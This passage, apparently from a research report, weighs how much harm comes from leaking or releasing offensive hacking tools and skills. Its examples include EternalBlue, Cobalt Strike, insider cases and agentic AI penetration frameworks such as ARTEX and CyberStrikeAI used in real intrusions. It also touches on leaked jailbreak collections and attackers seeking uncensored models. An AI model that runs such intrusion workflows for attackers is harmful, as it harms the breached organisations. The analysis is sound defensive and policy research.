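| Contents | Known techniques, no zero-days | A finished exploit for a flaw in most versions of Windows |
| Recipients | One state-sponsored group | Anyone with internet access |
| Remedy | Detection rules on the day of the announcement | A patch one month before the leak |
| Known attacks | None at the time of the announcement | WannaCry, NotPetya and others |

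FireEye's countermeasures surely helped, but its openness is not enough to explain the difference, because Windows users had a better remedy earlier. Microsoft's patch removed the flaw completely and was available 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but too few people had installed it. Microsoft also had no patch for some older versions of Windows, such as XP, until WannaCry was already spreading.

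The contents of the two collections explain more. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* covers 60 of the stolen tools. It classes 43% as already public and 40% as FireEye's own work based on known techniques, and FireEye had given too little detail to identify the rest. A capable spy service would have had equivalents for most of these tools. EternalBlue was much harder to replace. At the rate Ablon and Bogart estimated, outsiders have about a one-in-four chance of finding and disclosing a given flaw within five years. Skilled attackers could have built their own exploit by studying the patch, but the leak gave everyone a finished one within a month.

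The number of recipients also mattered. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thought sudden widespread use of FireEye's tools unlikely because the thieves had not released them. A spy service also has little reason to use a stolen tool when security products everywhere have just been updated to recognise it. In the earlier expression, n was about 1 for FireEye's tools and very large for EternalBlue.

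The lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence than it looks, since the reports date from the day of the announcement and the thieves could have altered the tools to avoid the detection rules. Still, FireEye's judgement that the theft would not greatly advance the attackers' abilities seems right. An AI red team that lost a file of well-known jailbreaks would be in a similar position. If it lost a reliable method that nobody else had, and many owners of the vulnerable systems would be slow to fix them, the loss would be closer to that of EternalBlue.

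### The dispute over releasing tools

Security professionals have argued for years about whether to release offensive tools. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, sets out both positions. Critics say that free tools arm attackers and save them from having to develop their own. Supporters reply that the tools teach defenders, keep professional testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed field. Many supporters also argue, as advocates of full disclosure do, that public pressure makes vendors act.

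There is good evidence that attackers save work by using open-source security tools. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Increasingly Abuse Open Source Security Tools* reports Kaspersky Lab's finding that groups were turning to free tools instead of writing or buying their own. Intezer reviewed thousands of reports on attackers, dating back to 2015, and found a steady rise in mentions of open-source offensive tools, although analysts may also have got better at recognising them. Some attackers use a tool unchanged. Others modify it, which still saves effort. Hilt and Zahravi explain in *From Defense to Offense* that these attackers disguise a well-known tool with a new delivery method, or use it as a template and rewrite parts of it.

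It is much less clear that the savings lead to more attacks. A group that could not download a remote access tool might buy or pirate one. Litvak told The Daily Swig that criminals have more reason than governments to rely on free tools, because they have less money for development. If so, withholding these tools would hinder criminals most and the best-funded spies very little. No one seems to have measured how many criminals would give up without them.

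The supporters' best example is Mimikatz. In 2013 Microsoft released a version of Windows that, by default, no longer kept passwords in memory in the form Delpy had criticised, and it later added stronger protections. Delpy's private warning had not persuaded Microsoft to make these changes. But attackers used Mimikatz throughout the two years before that release, and their break-ins may have persuaded Microsoft as much as the demonstration did. Many organisations kept using older versions of Windows for years afterwards, while Mimikatz gained new features.

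Published tools also make some attackers easier to catch. Because few legitimate programs contain injection libraries, Litvak could write detection rules that looked for their code. In June 2020, a search for one such library turned up malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, that almost no security product had detected. Recorded Future (2021) found that many attackers left Cobalt Strike on its default settings, which defenders could look for.

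This benefit partly depends on the harm. Defenders can recognise the library in Lazarus's malware because Lazarus copied it, but if the group could not have built the malware without the library, they would not have needed to. If Lazarus would have written its own version instead, the free library helped defenders. The benefit is also uneven. HITB's *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why*, a conference talk summary, makes the case for release on behalf of mature detection teams. A small company without such a team faces the same attackers but benefits only if its security products include the new rules.

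Hardly any data supports the claim about training. Many defenders learned their trade on Metasploit, but nobody has compared them with people who trained on something else. Hilt and Zahravi repeat a complaint from the detection specialist Florian Roth that many red-team exercises prove a network can be broken into without making the next break-in any easier to detect. Litvak said hard data on the benefits was missing, and doubted that the most complete tools do much good, because they give an attacker everything needed for the next intrusion.

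That doubt suggests a reasonable line between releasing a small program that demonstrates one technique and releasing a polished framework. The small program is usually enough to embarrass a vendor and let defenders write detection rules. The framework adds convenience, which professional testers can pay for. Litvak suggests that authors who release a tool should make it hard to use, or at least leave unusual values in it that defenders can spot. For instance, the login tickets that Mimikatz forges are valid for ten years by default, far longer than any real ticket. Careful attackers will change that value, but many others won't. Making a tool hard to use may become less effective as AI models learn to operate such tools for people who don't understand them.

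### The campaign against cracked Cobalt Strike

Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an association of health organisations that share information about threats, began a joint campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike in 2023. In March of that year, a US federal court allowed them to act against the servers criminals used to run the software. Fortra and its partners could then notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline. Police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency joined the campaign, and in July 2024 they flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries.

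The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* gives the results Fortra reported in 2025. Providers had taken down 593 of the 690 addresses, or 86%. The partners had seized more than 200 domains, and the average time between detecting and removing a malicious server had fallen to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. The number of unauthorised copies had fallen 80% over two years. According to ITPro, this figure refers to copies observed in daily use, so it would not include any that criminals had hidden well enough to avoid detection.

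Independent figures also show a steep fall, but it started too early for the campaign to be the whole explanation. The incident-response company Mandiant gives Beacon's share of its investigations for each year in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026):

| Year | Share of investigations involving Beacon |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% |
| 2021 | 28% |
| 2022 | 15% |
| 2023 | 10% |
| 2024 | 5% |
| 2025 | 2% |

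The share fell by nearly half in 2022, the year before the court order, and by an average of about half each year over the next three years. If the campaign had been the main cause, the decline should have sped up noticeably after 2022. Better detection is a plausible alternative explanation. Mandiant notes that attackers increasingly rely on legitimate software and on functions already in the victim's systems, which gives defenders less to detect. The campaign may still have kept the decline going after it would otherwise have slowed.

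Recorded Future counts servers instead of break-ins, and its figures look less encouraging. Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the servers it linked to offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Part of that drop came from tracking more tools, and the count includes some servers that legitimate testers run. Over the same period, the share for a rival tool, RedGuard, rose from about 2% to 5%, and the share for another, Supershell, rose from under 0.5% to more than 2%. In the first half of 2026, Recorded Future (2026) still found Cobalt Strike's Beacon among the malware most often associated with what attackers do after exploiting a flaw.

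The campaign probably made cracked copies less reliable and pushed some attackers towards other tools. It could do this because Cobalt Strike's owner has legal rights over it and Beacon has to contact a server that someone can shut down. Most of the 20 offensive tools that Recorded Future saw most often in 2025 are wholly or partly open source. Anyone may copy those, so there are no unlicensed copies for a court to act against.

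### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments tried a broader approach through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 41 states then coordinated export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added controls relating to "intrusion software". They defined this as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either extract data or make a program run someone else's instructions. Exporters needed a licence for the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and for the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not for the intrusion software itself.

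Security researchers objected that the definition described almost any exploit, including one written to prove a flaw to the maker of the flawed software. The control on technical knowledge worried them most. A researcher might need a licence before explaining a new attack to a vendor abroad, and so might a company whose engineers worked together from several countries. Because the rules exempted anything already public, researchers could post an exploit openly without a licence but might need one to send it privately to a foreign vendor. The exemption therefore made coordinated disclosure legally riskier than full disclosure, which gave researchers a perverse incentive to publish.

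In 2015 HP stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate new flaws so that vendors can fix them, because it was unsure about the export rules. The US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the rules that May, received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and went back to renegotiate the text.

In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the wording on systems for operating intrusion software to refer to command and control. These changes met the most practical objections, but researchers who share an attack technique for another purpose, such as building a test, may still have to work out whether they need a licence. The United States did not bring its own rules into force until 2022.

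There is little evidence that the controls kept tools from attackers. They depend on national authorities refusing licences, but Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015, even though the company's spyware sales had helped prompt the controls. Italy withdrew the licence the following year. The controls also exempted public material from the start, so they never covered free tools. Anyone can post Mimikatz or the free version of Metasploit online for worldwide download without the licence a company may need to sell an intrusion framework to vetted customers abroad.

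## People who took offensive skills to other employers

Export rules can apply to a person's help as well as to software. In September 2021, the US Justice Department used arms-export rules against three former intelligence and military staff who had hacked for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The men had needed a licence to sell their expertise abroad. According to *Prosecuting Project Raven*, a note on the case by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the department had never before charged hacking as a breach of those rules.

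### Project Raven

CyberPoint, a US company, began working for the UAE under a State Department licence to help the country defend itself. Zetter, in *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program*, interviewed David Evenden, whom a recruiter approached in June 2014, while he was still working for the NSA. Evenden expected to do defensive work, although the recruiter asked how he would hack the kind of Windows network that companies use and terrorists don't. In Abu Dhabi, however, he hacked for the UAE's equivalent of the NSA. The first targets were suspected terrorists, but the requests soon extended to the Qatari government and the travel of Qatar's royal family. CyberPoint's chief executive has long maintained that any offensive work was rogue activity.

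When the Americans began to object, the UAE moved the project to a local company, DarkMatter, which paid some analysts more than $200,000 a year and some managers close to half a million. CyberPoint had repeatedly warned its staff that Americans could not lawfully do this work for DarkMatter without a separate licence. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke joined anyway as senior managers. More than half a dozen of their colleagues, including Evenden, quit and went home. DarkMatter later spied on an Emirati activist, a British journalist and three American journalists.

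HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M*, which reprints part of the Justice Department's announcement, reports that the three men's team spent 18 months creating two systems, Karma and Karma 2, that could break into a smartphone without the owner doing anything. The phone's maker issued an update in September 2016 that made Karma much less useful, so the team built Karma 2 around a different exploit. The FBI warned the maker in the summer of 2017, and an update that August limited Karma 2 as well.

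A thief who had only a copy of the first exploit would have lost most of its value in September 2016. The team recovered in less than a year with a second exploit. It may have bought that one, since Zetter says the men were accused of helping the UAE procure zero-days as well as expertise. But someone still had to choose a worthwhile exploit and build a surveillance system around it. After the men left CyberPoint, they also sought continued access to its export-controlled information, partly through former colleagues.

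It is hard to say how much the Americans gave the UAE that it could not have got elsewhere. The UAE could not have trained such a team quickly, but it could buy finished spyware. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone, probably the UAE government, had tried to infect the iPhone of the activist Ahmed Mansoor with a product of the Israeli company NSO Group. The Americans probably let the UAE control its spying more closely and reach more targets than a vendor would have.

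The three men avoided trial by agreeing to pay a total of $1.685 million and cooperate with the FBI. Axios' *3 ex-U.S. intelligence officials confess to hacking for UAE* (2021) reports that they also accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster called the deal "extraordinarily lenient". Baier's share was $750,000, about 18 months' pay for a manager at the top rate Zetter reports.

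### Exploits sold with a support contract

Peter Williams mainly took files. He worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 until the mid-2010s, then joined a company that became part of Trenchant, the division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools (Uren, 2025). According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, over three years he stole eight exploit components meant only for the US government and select allies, and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

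The US Treasury found that the broker Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury sanctions Russian exploit broker Operation Zero*. The broker also advertises the Russian government as a customer.

The tools may have spread much further. In 2026 Google described Coruna, an iPhone-hacking toolkit with 23 components, which it had seen in attacks throughout 2025. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, a surveillance company's government customer used Coruna first, then Russian spies used it against Ukrainians, and then Chinese criminals used it to steal money. Two former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, describes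 the explanation that Williams was the source as speculation. If it is right, one insider's files passed from allied governments to ordinary thieves within a few years.

These components probably helped their buyers far more than FireEye's stolen tools would have. Governments pay for such exploits because few people can find or build them, so the buyers would have struggled to get equivalents elsewhere.

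Williams's contracts with the broker also promised him regular payments for "follow-on support". The broker evidently expected to need help after delivery, perhaps when a software update stopped a component from working. As a general manager, Williams may not have been able to provide that help himself, and once he lost access to Trenchant's engineers he could not pass on their work.

### Why skill travels with people

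Carrigan took the idea of tacit knowledge from MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists who studied what gets lost when knowledge travels without the people who use it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that making nuclear weapons depends on judgement that only experienced designers have. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, that judgement would die with the last designers. A later generation would have textbooks and drawings but would have to repeat much of the original work.

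In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes at length interviews with American nuclear weapons designers. A recruit who already knew the physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Recruits learned by working beside senior designers, who criticised their proposals. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. In the late 1980s the United States had about 50 good designers, down from a peak of 80. MacKenzie admits that the designers had a motive to stress their importance, since some were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests and their jobs were at risk.

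The other evidence is historical. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to make the original. That comparison exaggerates the role of skill, because the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country wrecked by the war.

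Britain fits the theory less well. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and brought their experience home, yet Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. A likely explanation is that the skill was spread across an organisation of several thousand people, so a few returning scientists could bring back only part of it. If so, hiring one expert is worth much less than hiring a team. Project Raven had about 35 Americans by the time Evenden left, including managers who already knew how an intelligence agency divides up such work.

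Hacking is easier to learn than bomb design because it is easier to practise. A hacker can try an idea on a spare computer and see the result in minutes, while a weapons designer might wait years for a test. But hacking knowledge goes out of date sooner, because companies keep changing the systems under attack. Someone who stops practising probably keeps a general sense of where to look for flaws but loses track of which methods still work. A former government hacker who joins another offensive team therefore stays current, while one who spends a few years in an unrelated job loses much of the skill.

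### Ransomware responders who became attackers

People can also misuse their skills while working for a respectable employer. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* identifies Ryan Goldberg as an employee of Sygnia, which helps companies recover from break-ins, and Kevin Martin as a ransomware negotiator for DigitalMint. In 2023 they and Angelo Martino, another negotiator, attacked American companies with BlackCat ransomware. Prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in 2025, and both received four years in prison. Information Age's *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks* notes that nobody accused either employer of involvement.

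The men could rent attack software, so they did not need to steal it from work. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* explains that BlackCat's developers rented out the ransomware and an extortion platform in return for 20% of each ransom. Customers had to choose the victims and break in themselves, and experience with other attackers' break-ins would have helped them do that. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which left each of the three men roughly $320,000 after the developers' share.

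BlackCat had more than 1,000 victims around the world, so its developers had plenty of capable customers. Three trained responders added little to that total, though they seriously harmed the companies they attacked, including a doctor's office whose patient data leaked.

The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* describes how Martino also sold BlackCat the confidential negotiating positions of his employer's clients in five cases, so that the attackers could demand as much as each client would pay. BlackCat could hardly have got this information from anyone else. The authorities seized $10 million in assets from him, about 30 times an equal share of that $1.2 million ransom. Some of the assets were digital currency, which may have risen in value, but he probably made much more from selling the secrets than from the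 hacking. A judge sentenced him to 70 months.

Martino knew a client's negotiating position because of his job. It was information, not a tool or a skill, and it was worth nothing once the client had paid.

### The anthrax letters

The most serious allegation against a defensive researcher is that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax spores that killed five people and sickened 17 others in the United States in 2001. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory for more than 20 years. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that he sent the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case was never tried.

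The FBI traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and could not explain why. His vaccine programme was failing before the attacks and revived after them. The FBI also considered him one of the very few researchers in the country who could have prepared the spores.

Two reviews found weaknesses in the science. The National Research Council reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, since some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit by a congressional watchdog, criticised the FBI for failing to measure the uncertainty in its results. Neither review took a position on whether Ivins was guilty.

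The council found no scientific basis for estimating what expertise the sender needed, and thought the preparation could have taken anywhere from a few days to several months. Even if Ivins was guilty, the case cannot show how much his career added to what a less experienced person could have done. The FBI had already misjudged Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory and seemed to have suitable expertise. It investigated him but later cleared him because he had never had access to the flask.

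If the FBI is right, access to the spores was as important as anything Ivins knew. ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax* describes two 2002 reviews that found security so poor that any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have walked out with a starter sample. One review cited a study that counted 11 earlier cases in which terrorists or other non-state groups got biological agents from legitimate collections. Most AI evaluators who write questions about biology never handle a pathogen, so they could pass on knowledge but not a sample.

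### How often it happens

Seven people admitted wrongdoing in the three hacking cases. That is a minimum, and turning it into a rate requires two numbers that nobody has. If k is the number of known offenders, N the number of people with serious offensive training, and d the chance that the authorities catch and publicly charge someone who misuses it, the share who misuse it is roughly

k / (dN)

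Suppose, as an invented example, that courts deal with five offenders in a decade (k = 5). The share who misused their training during that decade would then be:

| People trained (N) | Half of offenders caught (d = 0.5) | One in fifty caught (d = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 |

The same five convictions are consistent with such lapses being rare or common. The lower values of d are plausible. Williams stole components for three years, and DarkMatter's team operated from early 2016 until late 2019. A former intelligence officer who sells advice to a foreign government and never touches an American system might never be discovered.

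Project Raven is unusual because the group's approximate size is public. About a fifth of its roughly 35 people went home, but that is weak evidence about intelligence staff in general, because the recruiters had picked people who were willing to move abroad for high pay. The work then changed gradually, and Evenden says he would have had to repay around $30,000 to leave early. How often people misuse offensive skills probably depends heavily on who offers them work and on what terms, so a rate from one decade or country may not hold in another.

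### AI red-teamers

People who test AI models move between developers, governments and security firms, and the well-known moves are lawful. Paul Christiano, whose research group had started testing models for dangerous abilities, joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Will Pearce led AI red teams at Microsoft and Nvidia before co-founding Dreadnode, a company that builds AI tools for offensive security. Such moves spread offensive know-how, but to employers who want it for testing and defence and could often hire similar people elsewhere.

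Many AI red-teamers learned to hack before they tested a model, so the developers that hired them did not create that skill. The job mostly adds experience in eliciting a model's capabilities, such as knowing how to set up a scaffold and recognising when a model is close to succeeding at a task. This knowledge is partly tacit, and it may go out of date quickly because a method that works on one model can be useless or unnecessary on the next.

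A departing red-teamer could do more immediate damage with files, such as an unpublished collection of working jailbreaks, or with confidential facts like those Martino sold. For example, they could describe in one sentence a weakness that a developer has found but not yet fixed. That information would be useful only until the fix, but an attacker could not find it in any published paper.

None of the defendants in these cases was an AI red-teamer, and no criminal case against one for misusing skills from the job is widely known. There may still have been one, since a court might describe such a defendant as a security consultant. The number of people with relevant training is also even less certain than in ordinary hacking, because it could include contractors and the novices who take part in uplift studies. Prosecutions are slow, too. Baier, Adams and Gericke joined DarkMatter in January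 2016 and settled in September 2021. If a case involving an AI red-teamer took as long, misconduct that began in early 2024 would not reach a court until late 2029.

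## AI penetration-testing agents in real attacks

A good hacker takes years to train and can work on only a few networks at a time. An agentic offensive framework automates part of that work with software that anyone can copy and run against many networks at once. Developers published several of these frameworks for authorised testing in 2025 and 2026, and by autumn 2026 attackers were using them to break into companies and governments.

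### What a framework adds to a model

A model on its own only produces text. It can suggest a command for examining a server, but a person has to run it, read the result and ask what to do next. A framework automates this loop. It runs the command with an ordinary hacking tool, returns the output to the model and prompts it for the next step, until the job is done or the operator steps in. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) notes that ARTEX, the most widely deployed of these frameworks, does not include a model, so its users connect one of their choice.

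Frameworks also divide work among agents and let them share what they find. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes how ARTEX's main agent assigns tasks to planner and worker agents, which record what they learn in a shared graph. If one worker finds a password, another can try it elsewhere. The attacks themselves are mostly old. CyberStrikeAI connects a model to more than 100 existing security tools, and HexStrike AI to more than 150, so the frameworks mainly add coordination.

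Good coordination can make up for a weaker model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Anthropic also expects scaffolds to become what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. It gave its maximum risk score to a spying campaign it reported in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as a medium-risk group. They stood out because an AI agent coordinated the stages of their attack.

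### CyberStrikeAI from release to withdrawal

A developer who goes by Ed1s0nZ published the first code for CyberStrikeAI on GitHub on 8 November 2025. The project's page included an instruction to use it only on systems that the user owned or had permission to test.

Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, started tracking the tool after Amazon shared the address of a server that an attacker had used against Fortinet firewalls. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports 21 addresses running the tool between 20 January and 26 February 2026, mostly in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. Only one of the 21 was the server Amazon had identified. Some of the others may have belonged to legitimate testers, so the count is better evidence of interest in the tool than of attacks.

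Team Cymru also judged that the developer had some ties to the Chinese government. Ed1s0nZ had submitted CyberStrikeAI to a showcase run by Knownsec, a security company that reportedly works for Chinese intelligence and the military. Ed1s0nZ had also advertised an award from a vulnerability database that China's Ministry of State Security oversees, and later deleted the mention. A researcher could have both connections without working for the state, and neither shows that the government commissioned the tool.

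The most detailed account of an intrusion came from the Russian security company Kaspersky in November 2026. Attackers who probably spoke Chinese had targeted educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. According to Zorz, they broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then left the network alone for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its foothold and examined the machine within two minutes, then mapped the network for about five hours. A few days later it moved between machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers controlled administrator accounts for the whole network three to four days after installing the agent. Skilled intruders can do this by hand too, and with no similar attack by the same people for comparison, nobody can tell how much time the agent saved.

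A second intrusion, at an internet provider, was faster. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker was reading subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, and placed malicious code on three more servers within 13 minutes. When connections out of the network failed, the attacker had a relay working inside it within minutes. Microsoft connected the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised machines contacted a server that also displayed a CyberStrikeAI console. Microsoft could not tell which steps the AI took and which the operator took.

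ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and withdrew the free version on 26 November. It said it did this because attackers worldwide were using such tools, including CyberStrikeAI, at a speed and scale that had been unimaginable until recently. ThreatBook now offers a closed edition only to verified companies, so the decision also suited its business.

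By then, ThreatBook could not take the software back. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks, or copies of the project, and that independent copies stayed online. Many forks sit unused, but an attacker needs only one. ThreatBook could do little except warn people that the copies might not be safe. In the month before Microsoft's report, the attacker in the internet-provider case replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same server with a renamed version of ARTEX, which its developer had already withdrawn.

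### HexStrike AI and the forum claims

The evidence for attacks with HexStrike AI is much weaker. The security researcher Muhammad Osama released it in 2025 to speed up authorised testing. That September, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums claimed to have used it against three Citrix flaws, which had been public for about a week. Some were selling access to machines that looked vulnerable.

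Check Point's evidence was the forum posts, and it had not confirmed an intrusion when it described HexStrike AI as a platform "driving real-world attacks" (quoted in The Hacker News). Sellers on criminal forums have good reason to exaggerate, and a machine that looks vulnerable in a scan may not have been broken into.

In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, Otto (2026) reports that CISA's December 2026 guide named HexStrike AI alongside ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI. CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used ARTEX and other frameworks. This makes it more likely that HexStrike AI has been used in real attacks, but it does not establish that the 2025 forum claims were true.

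### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

A developer known as Autumn-27, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, released ARTEX on 26 July 2026. According to the FBI, attackers were using it by August. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also broke into a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, saying that it was meant for learning, research and authorised testing, and that the attacks had nothing to do with its author.

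People kept installing ARTEX after it was withdrawn. Intezer, the company where Litvak had mapped attackers' use of free tools, searched for ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators control the software. It found 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal (The Hacker News, *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, 2026). New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. Someone posted an English translation on the day the original disappeared. By late November, the translation had nearly 18,500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), compared with at most 2,000 for the original.

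The growth began before the withdrawal, so it does not by itself show that the withdrawal backfired. The figures imply about 150 new consoles a week between the end of August and 8 October, many times the August rate. News of the attacks probably attracted more users, and might have done so whatever the developer did. The total overstates the number of attackers. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice, and many consoles belonged to researchers and red teams.

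Withdrawing ARTEX may have made it a little riskier to use, since people then had to trust copies from strangers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, described one package with a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. People had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 exposed installations were running it in early November.

The clearest account of ARTEX in use comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which tracked Vapor Panda, a spying group with links to China. The group started using ARTEX on 17 October, nine days after the withdrawal. Over the next 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and US defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of them and continued working inside. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports a much higher figure, based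 on comments to the press: about 70% of the targets showed confirmed or moderate-confidence signs of intrusion, which would be at least 140 organisations. Nine is the safer figure for serious break-ins, though it could well be an underestimate.

Trent also reports that the agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a past ceiling of about 40 for a person at a keyboard. This rate measures only activity, and an agent can issue many commands while trying routes that fail. A person still chose the targets and gave instructions at important points. Against one Greek government body, the operator supplied a stolen 2022 export from its mail server. The export contained keys that had probably not changed since, which let the agent read mailboxes.

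Other reports from the same months suggest that Vapor Panda was not unusual:

- Google saw CAIRN and PentAGI in activity aimed at a US aerospace organisation and at organisations across Asia, according to Otto.
- Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked several campaigns for Unit 42 in which attackers' agents worked with standard tools.
- Switzerland's cybersecurity centre confirmed the country's first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion. They affected at least two sectors and included operators of critical infrastructure.
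- Italy's agency described a system of six agents, one coordinating and five carrying out different stages, that compromised large numbers of systems within hours.
- The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for threats, found about 4,200 exposed installations of AI hacking tools, as Abdullahi (2026), in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*, reports. Like Intezer's count, this one covers installations and not attacks.

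The builders of the five published frameworks were all security developers, as far as anyone knows:

| Framework | Builder | Best public evidence of use in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI | Muhammad Osama, a security researcher | Forum claims in 2025, and a place on CISA's list in 2026 |
| PentAGI | VXControl, a group of developers | Activity that Google observed |
| CAIRN | Developers in China | Activity that Google observed |
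| CyberStrikeAI | Ed1s0nZ, with ThreatBook as owner from September 2026 | Intrusions that Kaspersky and Microsoft investigated |
| ARTEX | Autumn-27 | Intrusions that CrowdStrike, Microsoft and others investigated |

### What attackers would have had anyway

CISA's guide states that the frameworks let attackers work faster and reach more organisations, but do not change their methods or the flaws they exploit. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the autumn attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

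Familiar attacks can still do a lot of extra damage when they take less time and skill to carry out. Many organisations have old weaknesses that nobody has exploited because no skilled attacker has had the time. If a framework lets a group attack 200 organisations instead of 20 with the same methods, there are many more potential victims. This raises h, the harm each attacker adds, in the earlier expression n(1 − r)h.

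The frameworks' effect on n, the number of attackers who can use them, is less certain. Italy's agency believes they let less experienced attackers reach a scale and effectiveness that used to require skilled people, but Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint sees criminals struggling with them. On Russian-language forums, people ask for tutors, offer to work for free to learn, and look for uncensored models to connect. The software is free, but running it still takes skill. Gray is watching for hosted services that would run everything for a fee, much as BlackCat's developers rented out ransomware. Such a service would probably bring in more new attackers than another free framework.

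The counterfactual also depends on r, the chance that attackers would soon have had an equivalent. Some can clearly build their own. Google found Russian-speaking attackers with a private system, which Google named exploit_agent. The system uses leading commercial-grade models and models on the attackers' own machines. It compares popular software before and after each security update, works out what the update fixed, and then writes and runs an exploit. This automates the patch comparison that attackers have long done by hand. Google believes exploit_agent carried out the first attack run by AI from start to finish, and found signs that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also saw a China-linked group building a framework, probably for espionage.

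Attackers can also adapt general-purpose agents. The system Italy's agency described ran on DeepSeek Harness with an added "Red Team Mode", and another attacker used Hermes Agent. A group with good programmers could therefore have replaced any one published framework within weeks or months. But exploit_agent's builders could have learned from published frameworks before writing their own, so their tool is slightly weaker evidence for this than it seems.

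However, a group that is able to build a framework may not have built one. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and CrowdStrike had never seen it use AI tools for intrusions before ARTEX. Microsoft found a second China-linked group, Storm-0940, using the same software. The free version probably led both groups to work this way sooner than they would have on their own. r is close to 1 for a group like the one behind exploit_agent, lower for a competent group that had not yet built anything, and lower still for the people looking for tutors.

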